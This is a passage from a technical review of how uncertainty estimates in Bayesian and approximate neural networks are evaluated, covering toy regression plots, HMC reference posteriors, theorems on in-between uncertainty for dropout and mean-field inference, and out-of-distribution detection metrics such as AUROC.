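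Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout on a toy curve with a gap in the training data. The curve was a sine wave plus a parabola, with random coefficients, and the training inputs excluded the interval from −0.5 to 0.5. They fitted a Gaussian process (GP), a Bayesian neural network sampled with a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and a dropout network to 15, 50 and 150 points, and plotted 95% intervals (about ±2 standard deviations). The intervals of the GP and the Bayesian neural network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those of the dropout network kept about the same width everywhere.

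Researchers now draw the same plots for much larger models. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) prompts language models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with a few numerical examples and splits the uncertainty of their predictions for new inputs. One test problem is a straight line with slope −1 and noise of standard deviation 2, and another has gaps in the data. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) draws half its inputs from the range −8 to −2 and half from 2 to 8. It repeats the plot for six kinds of data, including counts and yes-or-no outcomes, which reduces the risk of favoring a method that happens to suit one curve.

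### What should the band do?

Authors judge these plots by different criteria. Valdenegro-Toro expects the uncertainty band to widen in proportion to distance from the training data. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) trains on the cubic between −4 and 4 and tests out to ±6. Its criterion is that the band should exactly cover the gap between the prediction and the true curve.

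The two rules conflict, because a band that grows in proportion to distance from the data can be too narrow to cover the error. The original cubic experiments used networks with one layer of rectified linear units, which compute piecewise linear functions, so their predictions become straight lines far enough from the data. Suppose the data end at x = 4 and the prediction continues along the cubic's tangent, which has a slope of 48. It predicts 112 at x = 5 and 160 at x = 6, where the true values are 125 and 216, so the errors are 13 and 56. A band that grows in proportion to distance and exactly covers the error at x = 5 has a half-width of only 26 at x = 6, where it needs 56.

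A deeper problem with the exact-cover rule is that it makes the band's score depend on facts the learner had no way of knowing. If the true curve instead followed x³ only up to x = 4 and then continued as a straight line with slope 48, a learner could receive exactly the same 20 training points, fit the same network and draw the same band. Yet the correct half-width at x = 6 would be 0 instead of 56. Averaging the rule over many possible curves makes more sense, but that again requires a prior.

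### One observation, two correct bands

A GP shows how much depends on the prior, because we can compute its band exactly. Take the most common covariance function, in which the outputs at two inputs a distance d apart have covariance exp(−d²/2ℓ²). The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the curve may change. Let the prior variance be 1, the noise variance 0.01, and let there be a single observation at x = 0. The general formula for the posterior variance, which Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, give in matrix form, then reduces to

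variance at x = 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²) / 1.01

The table gives its square root, the standard deviation of the curve, for two length scales.

| Distance from the observation | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At x = 1, one band is more than twice as wide as the other, although both are exact. The faster someone believes the curve can change, the more unsure they should be at that point. Both bands look right because they are narrow at the observation and widen away from it. They have the same shape, except that one is stretched horizontally by a factor of three.

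We can't tell from the observation which length scale to use, either. Both priors give the value at x = 0 the same distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01, so whatever value we observe is equally likely under both. More observations would help. Djupskås and colleagues set the parameters of their GP by maximising the probability of the training data, and with 50 points on a wavy curve that rules out many length scales. But the points only show how the curve behaves where they lie, so using the same length scale beyond them is a further assumption.

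Even an exact posterior can fail the visual test. If we know that the curve repeats every two units, an observation at x = 0 is as informative about x = 2 as about x = 0, so the correct standard deviation at x = 2 is again 0.10. Valdenegro-Toro's sine wave is also periodic, and a learner who knew its period was 2π should keep a narrow band out to 2π and would therefore fail the exercise.

A method can also easily pass the test without estimating anything. For example, the standard deviation around any fitted curve could be set to 3 plus ten times the distance to the nearest training input. The band would be narrow at the data, widen in gaps and grow linearly with distance beyond the ends. Its width would not depend on the network or on the outputs the network was trained on.

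One could reply that hardly anyone expects a toy curve to be periodic, and that most people believe only that nearby inputs have similar outputs and distant ones need not. Given that belief, uncertainty should widen somewhat away from the data, and a method that shows no widening is hard to defend. That seems right to me, but the belief doesn't determine how much the uncertainty should widen.

### Tuning and selection

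Many methods have a setting that controls the width of the uncertainty band away from the data but hardly affects the fit. Wilson and colleagues' method, NUQLS, replaces a trained network with an approximation that is linear in the weights. It makes several copies, adds random noise of standard deviation γ to the weights of each, retrains them on the same data and uses the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. A network with more weights than data points can fit the data in many ways, so retraining removes only the part of the noise that changes predictions at the training points. The remaining noise makes the copies' predictions differ elsewhere. Their equations imply that doubling γ doubles the width of the band beyond the data and leaves the fit at the training points unchanged.

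The first figure in the NUQLS paper compares six methods on the cubic, with bands of ±3 standard deviations. According to the caption, three of them "clearly" perform poorly, deep ensembles do better, and both NUQLS and a related method that puts a Gaussian around the trained weights of a linearised network do well. The shape of the NUQLS band is evidence about the method, since γ doesn't affect it. The width is weaker evidence, because it depends on γ, which acts as a prior variance, and the 20 or so points on the plot give little information about the right width at x = 6.

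The same goes for the penalty weight in *Deep Evidential Regression*, where a smaller value makes the uncertainty outside the data vanish and a larger one inflates it. If researchers adjust such a setting until the band looks right, the plot shows only that the method can produce the expected picture, not that it would have done so on a problem where nobody knew what to expect. This objection applies less to Hernández-Lobato and Adams's probabilistic backpropagation, which sets its prior and noise parameters from the data.

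Even researchers who tune nothing can choose among plots, because the results vary with the random inputs and starting weights. With 20 inputs spread at random over [−4, 4], there is a 7% chance that none falls between 3 and 4, and about one draw in seven leaves either that stretch or the one between −4 and −3 empty. In such a draw, the band would start to widen a full unit earlier. If a method gives a pleasing plot one time in ten, a researcher who tries ten seeds has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

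Repeating runs with different seeds takes little compute on problems this small. Djupskås and colleagues show one run in their main figures, but they repeated each experiment with four seeds and trained the dropout network with 100. The mean curves differed a good deal, with squared errors between 0.14 and 0.33 for the four seeds, while the band stayed flat in all of them. The flat band therefore reflects how dropout behaves in this setting rather than one unusual run.

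### Judging without a number

Verdicts on toy plots are often brief. In *Bayesian Linear Regression on Deep Representations* (2019), Moberg, Svensson and colleagues write that the predictive distribution in their toy plot "looks sensible", then move on to scores on standard data sets. Moukari and colleagues object to checking uncertainty visually, calling it "neither appropriate nor statistically accurate".

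In *Beware of Validation by Eye*, Braun, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge fits by eye. They showed 46 people scatterplots of 100 points with a line drawn through them and asked whether the line was too steep, too flat or about right. Only about 60% accepted lines within the 95% confidence interval of the true fit, and about 35% accepted lines off by more than three times that limit. Another 64 people, who adjusted the line themselves, did better. In a second experiment, with 108 people, adding a confidence band to the plot did not improve accuracy as the researchers had hoped.

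Most of these participants were not experts, and they were judging the slope of a line, not the width of a band. Researchers who look at error bands every week may well do better. But the participants' task was easier in one respect, because the points on the screen determined the right answer, whereas there are no points at x = 6 to judge a band against.

Statisticians can make visual judgement stricter with a lineup, in which viewers try to pick out the real plot from among plots of data simulated to satisfy the model's assumptions. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) applied this method to plots of regression errors. Conventional tests were more sensitive than viewers to small departures from the assumptions, and often rejected models whose plots looked no different from the simulated ones. But each test is designed to detect one kind of fault, while viewers noticed several kinds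 without being told which to look for.

A lineup test of error bands would work inside the training interval, where we can simulate outcomes from the predicted distribution and check whether the real outcomes stand out among them. Outside that interval, the simulated plots would have to show correct bands, and we would need a reference posterior to draw them.

An alternative to judging plots by eye is to compute a score. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), which studies networks that work out a camera's position from an image, replaces plots of uncertainty against error with the rank correlation between the two. This correlation is 1 if larger errors always come with higher uncertainty. It makes methods easy to compare, but it stays the same if we multiply every uncertainty by ten, a mistake that would be hard to miss on a plot.

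A toy problem provides a true value for aleatoric uncertainty because whoever made the data chose the noise. Choi and colleagues use this in a second panel, which plots their estimated standard deviation alongside the true one. The two curves nearly coincide in the noisy region, and they could have reported the average difference as a number. They interpret the widening outside [−4, 4] as epistemic uncertainty, but they had no true curve to compare it with.

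### From one dimension to images

Researchers usually plot one-input regressions to judge how a method will behave on larger problems, and the plots have a mixed record of predicting this.

Djupskås and colleagues found the same pattern with two inputs as with one. They trained on points around a circular hole. The GP was less certain inside the hole, but the dropout network's variance was the same everywhere, despite large errors inside the hole. Moukari and colleagues found the opposite when they moved from the cubic to photos. They scored each method by rescaling its uncertainties until they covered a fixed share of the errors, then averaging the rescaled uncertainties. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than a constant band. On the cubic, bagging, which trains each network on a different subset of the data, scored best at 0.22, and Monte Carlo dropout scored worst at 0.9.

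They then had networks estimate the distance to every point in photos of rooms. On the example image they discuss, dropout was one of the two best methods and bagging did poorly. The largest errors were at a window, where dropout was uncertain and bagging was not. One image is weak evidence, and the authors describe the toy scores as very noisy. Still, the reversal makes sense if the two tasks test different things. Errors on the cubic are largest outside the data, whereas windows are common in photos of rooms but their distance is hard to measure.

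The method of Choi and colleagues also did less well on images at first. It splits each output into a length and a direction, and measures uncertainty by how far the predicted direction vector's length is from one. After the convincing plot on the cubic, they tested whether the method gave higher uncertainty to images from outside CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. When the outside images resembled the training classes, the method gave an outside image higher uncertainty than a CIFAR-10 image 82% of the time. Using the network's highest class probability instead achieved 87%. They attribute this to training on single labels, which pushed predictions too close to one class or another, a problem a regression plot could not have revealed because regression has no classes. Blending pairs of training images raised the method's figure to 88%.

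Distance from the training data is also less clear for images. On the cubic, x = 6 is two units from the data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and shifting a photo of a striped shirt by one pixel can change most of them without changing what the photo shows. Whether a network treats the shifted photo as near the training data or far from it depends on which variations it has learned to ignore, and a problem with one input has almost none of these.

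### What plots are good for

Training a small network on 20 points takes seconds on an ordinary computer, so a researcher can plot a dozen variants before starting on a large benchmark. Some faults are obvious at once, such as an uncertainty band that shrinks to zero width outside the data or one that misses most of the training points. Such a fault on an easy problem is a reason to doubt the method, though a good plot is only weak evidence that the method works.

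Plots are most useful for testing a specific claim. Gal and Ghahramani derived Monte Carlo dropout as an approximation to a Gaussian process (GP), so Djupskås and colleagues expected it to behave like one. However, dropout was sometimes more certain in the gap between the data than near the data. This doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because the three models had different priors. The Bayesian network used smooth tanh units, the dropout network used rectified linear units, and the GP's covariance function corresponded to neither. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before rejecting the method.

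A plot can also help find the cause of a fault. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starts, the band widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much like those of the GP and the Bayesian network. Networks with different starts make similar predictions where there are data and diverge where there are none, whereas switching off random units in a single network changes its output by about the same amount everywhere. An average score over test points would have shown that the combination was better, but not where the improvement came from.

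## Toy problems with a computed reference posterior

Once we fix the network, the prior over its weights and the noise level, the data in a toy regression problem determine a single posterior. With one input and 80 data points, we can compute it very accurately. Any method meant to approximate that posterior should produce nearly the same error band, so we can evaluate the method by measuring how much its band differs.

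### Computing the reference

Researchers obtain the reference posterior either by sampling from the actual network's posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) or by computing the exact posterior of a Gaussian process (GP). A network with a suitably scaled prior becomes this GP when its hidden layers are infinitely wide. An HMC run may end before it has explored the whole posterior, and the GP is a slightly different model from a real network, which has finite width. When the two agree, both are probably close to the network's true posterior.

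Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, points out that nobody can be certain an HMC run was long enough, so researchers can only look for signs that it was too short. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) gives a thorough example of such checks while testing a network that outputs approximate posteriors directly. Its reference for 144 synthetic problems came from four separate chains with a million draws each. One check, called R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, since chains that have all explored the same posterior should look alike. Another estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the correlated ones. On a smaller set of tasks, the long runs had an average error of 0.00063 in the posterior mean, against 0.047 for the network, so errors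 in the reference could hardly have affected the comparison.

The comparison also needs a measure of distance, and there is no agreed one. Farquhar lists four candidates, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence in either direction, and each can apply to the weights, the functions or the predictions. If the posterior has two peaks, one direction of the divergence favours a Gaussian that covers both, while the other favours a Gaussian that covers only one. For a toy regression, the simplest option is to compare the standard deviations of the predicted curve at each input.

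### Ten methods against HMC

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, compared ten methods with HMC on two curves. The first was y = 0.1x³ plus noise of variance 0.25, a flatter version of the usual cubic, with 80 training inputs in [−4, −1] and [1, 4]. The second was y = −(1 + x) sin(1.2x) plus noise of variance 0.04, with 80 training inputs in [−6, −2] and [2, 6] and only two in the middle. On both problems, 200 test inputs covered the whole range, including the gap between the two intervals.

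The networks had one hidden layer of 50 rectified linear units, a standard Gaussian prior on every weight and the correct noise level. Yao and colleagues ran HMC for 50,000 iterations of 100 simulation steps each. They discarded the first 40,000 iterations and kept every twentieth iteration after that, which left 500 samples. They checked the traces of individual weights for convergence.

The comparison included mean-field variational inference, probabilistic backpropagation, dropout and an ensemble. It also included black-box α, which replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a broader family of divergences, and three methods that allow the weights to depend on each other (matrix Gaussian, normalizing flows and hypernetwork). The last two methods, SGLD and SGHMC, are samplers that reduce computation by using small batches of data. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the test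 points, where higher is better, and the average width of the 95% interval.

| Method | Log-likelihood, first curve | Width, first curve | Log-likelihood, second curve | Width, second curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 1.79 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 1.67 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.81 |
| Black-box α | −0.48 | 3.21 | −5.41 | 6.57 |
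| Matrix Gaussian | −0.34 | 2.45 | −26.69 | 1.47 |
| Normalizing flows | −0.30 | 2.04 | −13.85 | 0.92 |
| Hypernetwork | −0.34 | 2.31 | −12.55 | 1.21 |
| Dropout | −0.33 | 2.12 | −5.99 | 1.64 |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 1.50 |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 1.37 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 2.62 |

On the first curve, seven of the ten methods score better than the reference. Probabilistic backpropagation scores best, at −0.25 against the reference's −0.42, and its mean curve matches HMC's. But its 95% band is far too narrow. The band is 2.01 wide, and the noise alone would make it 1.96 wide, so it includes almost no epistemic uncertainty.

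The narrow band scores higher because the true curve happens to stay within 0.1 of zero between −1 and 1, where there are no data, so a network that simply joins up the two sides is nearly right. Suppose both methods predict a mean of 0 at some point in this gap, and that HMC gives the curve a variance of 1 there while probabilistic backpropagation gives it 0.01. Noise adds 0.25 to each variance. If the true curve is at 0, the expected log-likelihood is −0.73 for the narrow band and −1.13 for HMC's. If we instead average over curves drawn from the posterior, HMC scores higher, at −1.53 against −2.65.

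This holds in general. The log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so the exact posterior has the best expected score when the prior really does describe how the curves arise. A test set contains only one curve, and on one curve an approximation can win by being wrong in a convenient direction. (The test points probably made it easier still. The root-mean-square errors of about 0.12 to 0.29 are well below the noise's standard deviation of 0.5, which suggests that the test values lay on the true curve without noise.)

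The second curve swings up and down in the region with two training points, and there the same method has the worst score, −106.78. On this problem, the scores are a reasonable but imperfect guide to how close a method is to HMC. SGHMC scores slightly better than HMC with a band almost 50% wider, and black-box α scores better than the ensemble with a band more than four times as wide.

The average width can be misleading too. On the first curve, mean-field variational inference has an average width close to HMC's, yet Yao and colleagues report from their plots that its variance is too low. Both can be true if its band is too narrow in the gap and too wide elsewhere.

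Tuning did not correct this. Yao and colleagues ran each method from 20 random starts and kept the run with the best validation score, but on the first curve the validation inputs came from the same two intervals as the training inputs, so the score did not depend on the band's width in the gap. Poor optimisation doesn't seem to fully explain this either, because starting three of the variational methods from the average of the HMC samples gave similar results.

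### Why some bands cannot widen in a gap

For two common methods, the failure has a mathematical cause. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) asked whether any setting of the approximation could give in-between uncertainty in networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. They proved two limits on the variance of the network's output f(x), excluding noise.

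The theorem for mean-field Gaussians concerns a point r on the line segment between two points p and q. It requires either that the segment passes through the origin and r is closer to the origin than p and q are, or that the segment crosses a plane where one input is zero at a right angle and r is closer to that plane than p and q are. Then

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

With one input, this bound applies between clusters on either side of zero. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at x = −1 and at x = 1, it is at most 0.14 anywhere between them, whatever the exact posterior is.

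The theorem for Monte Carlo dropout is stricter. If dropout applies to the hidden units and not to the inputs, Var f(x) is a convex function of x, so between any two points it never rises above the line joining its values at those points. In the same example, the standard deviation between the clusters is at most 0.1.

The proof for dropout takes a few lines. The network's output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢ · max(0, aᵢ(x)) + b

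where aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i. Since the inputs are never dropped, the first layer's weights are fixed numbers and aᵢ(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant. Only the output weights wᵢ are random, and dropout switches them on and off independently. The variances of independent terms add up, so

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. Under mean-field variational inference, the first layer is random as well, which adds a second term to the variance. That term may not be convex, so the bound for mean-field Gaussians is looser.

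This result depends on the output weights being independent. If they were correlated, the formula would contain covariance terms, and negative ones could cancel the variance at the data while leaving it large in between. An earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019), illustrates this with two hidden units. The network's output is a line with two kinks, which has to pass through one data point on the left and another on the right. The kinks can lie almost anywhere in between, so a good posterior spreads probability over many positions. But if a kink moves to the right, the line has to climb more steeply afterwards to reach the second point. A posterior with independent weights cannot link the slope to the kink's position, so its functions either miss the data or have their kinks fixed in place.

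The theorem also helps explain a result from Djupskås and colleagues, who found that combining dropout networks from different random starts widened the band in a gap. The combined variance includes the variance between the networks' mean predictions, which the theorem doesn't restrict.

The narrow band could still be correct, because the exact variance in Bayesian linear regression is also convex. Foong and colleagues therefore needed a reference posterior. They placed two clusters of points in a plane and fitted a network with 50 hidden units in four ways. HMC and the infinite-width GP gave almost indistinguishable results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field variational inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them. Since HMC used the same network and prior, this confidence must come from the approximation.

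### Gaps cut into real data

In their earlier paper, Foong, Li and colleagues also looked for the problem in nine standard regression data sets, which had no reference posterior. Researchers usually choose test points at random, so nearly every test point has training points around it. For their "gap splits", Foong and colleagues instead sorted the data by one input, removed the middle third as the test set and trained on the rest, repeating this for every input.

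Little changed on seven of the nine data sets, but some methods failed badly on the other two. The table shows average log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Linearised Laplace puts a Gaussian with correlated weights around the trained solution of a linearised network.

| Method | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
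| Single trained network | −1.12 | −104.53 | 5.48 | −260.25 |
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.82 | −100.16 | 5.79 | −385.33 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.49 | 6.40 | −15.66 |

Mean-field variational inference looks about as good as linearised Laplace on the random splits, but on the gap splits it does no better than a network with no uncertainty about its weights. Chance plays a part in this result, as it did with Yao and colleagues' two curves. Confident interpolation does badly on energy and naval, where the middle third of the data behaves unlike the rest, but it was apparently good enough on the other seven data sets.

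The later paper used the naval data, which describe ship propulsion systems, to test whether the missing uncertainty matters for a decision. Each model started with five labelled points and then chose 50 more, one at a time, each time taking the one where its prediction had the highest variance. With the GP, this reduced the test error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random choices. With mean-field variational inference and one hidden layer, the error was 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random choices (always predicting the average gives about 1). This model had picked too many points at the edges of the data and none from the clusters nearest the centre.

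### Whether depth restores the missing uncertainty

Both theorems apply only to networks with one hidden layer. For two hidden layers, Foong and colleagues proved nearly the opposite. For any continuous mean function and any continuous non-negative variance function on a closed and bounded region, there is a network with two hidden layers that matches both as closely as we like, under either a mean-field Gaussian or dropout of the hidden units.

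The construction for mean-field Gaussians uses only two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so both units compute practically fixed functions of x. One computes the desired mean, up to a constant, and its output weight is almost exactly 1. The other computes the square root of the desired variance, and its output weight is random with mean 0 and variance 1. This second unit therefore adds nothing to the output's mean and adds the square of its value, which is the desired variance, to the output's variance.

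A suitable approximation exists, but training may not find it. Foong and colleagues compared trained approximations with the GP using an overconfidence ratio, the GP's standard deviation divided by the approximation's, at 300 points on a line through the two clusters. A perfect approximation has a ratio of 1 everywhere. HMC stayed close to 1 with one and two hidden layers, the only depths at which they could get it to converge reliably. Mean-field variational inference and dropout often had ratios around 10 between the clusters and somewhat below 1 at the clusters, and adding layers did not help. When they started training from a solution that already had the right uncertainty band, training removed the uncertainty between the clusters, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause.

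Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mean-field inference. They argued mainly that depth creates correlations even when every weight is independent. If a signal passes through weight a and then splits between weights b₁ and b₂, the two paths have strengths ab₁ and ab₂, which rise and fall together because they share a. They proved that in a network without nonlinear units, three layers of independent weights can produce a correlation between any two entries of the product of the weight matrices. They also extended the result on two hidden layers from the mean and variance of the predictive distribution to the whole distribution. They acknowledged that this may require extremely wide networks and that variational inference might not find the solution.

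They then used HMC to look at the posterior itself. They trained networks of about 1,000 weights and up to ten hidden layers to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They fitted two Gaussians to one peak of the sampled posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Ignoring the correlations made the approximation much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deep ones.

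This is direct evidence, but the reference has weaknesses. In networks with rectified linear units, the accuracy of the HMC samples fell from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the deeper samples may be less reliable. They also started every chain from a mean-field solution to help the sampler find a peak quickly, so it may have found the peaks that best suit mean-field inference.

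Farquhar and colleagues show one example of in-between uncertainty in a mean-field network. With one hidden layer, the mean-field band stayed narrow between two clusters, and with three layers it widened, though not as much as HMC's. They used a "temperature" that shifts the balance between prior and data, and set it to 65 after trying values from 0.1 to 100. They claim only that a deep mean-field network can have in-between uncertainty, which this one tuned run shows, but the run doesn't show that such a network usually will.

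Farquhar and colleagues also question how much the one-layer theorem matters in practice. The theorem doesn't directly address the variance of classification decisions. It also becomes weak when there are many input dimensions, because the bound at a general point is a sum over the corners of a box around that point. With ten dimensions, the box has 1,024 corners, so the variance inside could be up to 1,024 times the average at the corners. Foong and colleagues' largest experiment, on the naval data, had 14 input dimensions and at most 55 training points, which is far from typical uses of deep learning.

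For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues rely on predictive performance. On ImageNet, for example, a mean-field method reached 67.4% accuracy and a method with correlated weights reached 66.4% with the same architecture. That is a good reason to use the mean-field method, which needs less computation, but it is weak evidence that the method is close to the posterior, since Yao and colleagues showed that a poor approximation can outscore a good one. The two groups' theorems don't contradict each other. Researchers still dispute whether ordinary training finds the good approximations that depth makes possible. It mostly has not in the small regression problems where someone has checked against a reference.

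### A bad model or bad inference

A prediction can be poor because the network and prior don't suit the data or because the approximation is far from the posterior. Yao and colleagues object that test scores mix up these two problems. A reference posterior computed with HMC separates them, because HMC's score reflects how well the network and prior suit the data, apart from any sampling error, and a method's distance from HMC reflects how well it approximates the posterior.

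A reference posterior doesn't show whether the prior was sensible. In Yao and colleagues' network, every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. If the biases do too, the prior standard deviation of the curve at x = 0 is about 5, because each of the 50 hidden units contributes a variance of ½ and the output bias contributes 1. The true curve stays within 0.1 of zero there. HMC's wide band in the gap is correct for a prior that allows bumps 50 times as large, and Yao and colleagues say that the model is more flexible than this curve requires. Probabilistic backpropagation would have been the better choice for predicting this curve, but a practitioner could not have known that in advance.

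The same prior gets worse with depth. Foong and colleagues calculate that with four hidden layers of 50 units, it gives the network's output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, whereas data are normally rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They avoid this by shrinking the prior variance of each weight in proportion to the number of inputs to its layer. They also concede that an unreasonable prior and a poor approximation could together give useful uncertainty estimates, which would then owe little to Bayesian reasoning.

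Researchers have also argued about whether the prior or the sampling is at fault in large networks. Izmailov and colleagues cite 2020 work on "cold posteriors", which are posteriors sharpened by raising them to a power greater than 1. These often predict better than the posterior given by Bayes' rule. According to Foong and colleagues, Wenzel and colleagues studied the effect in deep image networks, judged the sampling accurate enough and blamed the prior.

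A prior over weights is hard to choose partly because hardly anyone has beliefs about individual weights. Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces*, note that it is also hard to tell what such a prior implies about the function. They put a GP prior on the function directly and use a neural network only for the mean of the approximate posterior. They report that their method does not underestimate uncertainty between clusters of data. The user still has to choose the GP's length scale, which affects the width of the uncertainty band.

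### References for larger networks

The obvious objection to all these comparisons is that toy problems are small. Izmailov and colleagues tried to answer it by using HMC to sample the posteriors of a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and of a text network on film reviews.

They released the samples, and Farquhar used them to revisit the question of correlated weights. Many layers showed almost no correlations, but some layers in the middle and later parts of the image network did show them. The evidence is limited because there were only 240 samples per chain for CIFAR-10 and 150 for CIFAR-100. A layer with 1,000 weights has nearly half a million pairs, and 150 samples cannot estimate that many correlations well.

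*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) describes a NeurIPS 2021 competition in which entrants had to reproduce the predictions of an HMC reference rather than the correct labels, so a more accurate network could lose. On their page, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the organisers allow data augmentation (training on altered copies of images), which usually makes a network more accurate, but remind entrants that the HMC sampler did not use it.

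The competition used two measures for classification, agreement and total variation. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which a method and HMC give the highest probability to the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. If HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and a method gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, they agree on the class and the total variation is 0.2.

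*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the top three results. On CIFAR-10, the winner, which used a variational method, had an agreement of 78.7% with HMC and a total variation of 0.198. The runners-up had agreements of 77.8% and 77.3%. The winner still chose a different class from HMC on about one image in five, a much larger gap than those between the entries. On a set of medical images, the second-placed entry was slightly closer to HMC than the winner on both measures.

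HMC has remained the reference since then. Gillis and Trappenberg still call the 2021 runs the gold standard and conclude from them that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from the posterior. Scientists also run HMC on their own problems when the networks are small enough. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification* (2024) ran it alongside variational inference, dropout and ensembles on telescope images, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses it to check variational inference and ensembles on a physics classification problem.

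For modern deep networks, the reference posterior may itself be inaccurate. *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025) reports that sampling methods such as HMC require an extreme amount of computation for these networks and cannot fully explore a posterior with many separate peaks. If a chain samples only some of the peaks, its uncertainty band will probably be too narrow. An ensemble that covers more peaks could then look too uncertain by comparison while being closer to the true posterior.

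## Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks and how papers use them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detection benchmark tests whether a model is more uncertain about inputs from a different data set than about new inputs from the data set it learned from. Unlike a toy plot, it produces a number. It also needs no reference posterior, so researchers can run it on networks far too large for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). In their *probly* benchmark of November 2026, Hofman and colleagues describe it as a standard task that researchers mostly use as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

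### The protocol

The researcher trains a network on one data set, say CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. The foreign data set might be SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The test then has three steps:

1. Take the CIFAR-10 test images and an equal number of SVHN images, and resize them all in the same way.
2. Compute one uncertainty score for each image, such as the mutual information across an ensemble.
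3. Rank all the images by score and measure how consistently the SVHN images rank above the CIFAR-10 images.

The network usually sees no foreign images during training. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) explains that there can be infinitely many kinds of foreign input, so no training set could cover them all.

The usual measure for the last step is AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random in-distribution one. Suppose four in-distribution images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD images score 0.25, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each OOD image with each in-distribution image gives 16 pairs.

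| OOD score | In-distribution scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | all four | 4 |
| 0.9 | all four | 4 |

Thirteen of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the model is usually more certain about the out-of-distribution images than about the in-distribution ones.

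Some papers instead report the false positive rate at 95% true positives, where "positive" means in-distribution. The researcher picks a threshold that accepts 95% of the in-distribution images, then reports the share of OOD images that it also accepts. Four in-distribution images are too few for 95%, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts all four, along with two of the four OOD images, so the rate is 50%. Accepting only three lowers the threshold to 0.3 and the rate to 25%. The 2017 paper introduced a detector called ODIN and reported that it cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

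The AUROC and the false positive rates depend only on the order of the scores, not their scale. If all eight scores are divided by a thousand, the same 13 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is still 0.81, and the false positive rates don't change either. But if the scores are mutual information in nats, the original model has considerable epistemic uncertainty about the last foreign image, at 0.9, while the rescaled model has almost none, at 0.0009.

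Neither measure depends on how common foreign inputs are, although this strongly affects what fraction of a detector's alarms are correct in use. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 inputs are foreign. A detector that lets 95% of the in-distribution inputs through raises 495 false alarms. If it misses 4.3% of the foreign inputs, as ODIN did, it catches about 96 of them, so only about one alarm in six is correct.

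### From handwritten letters to ImageNet

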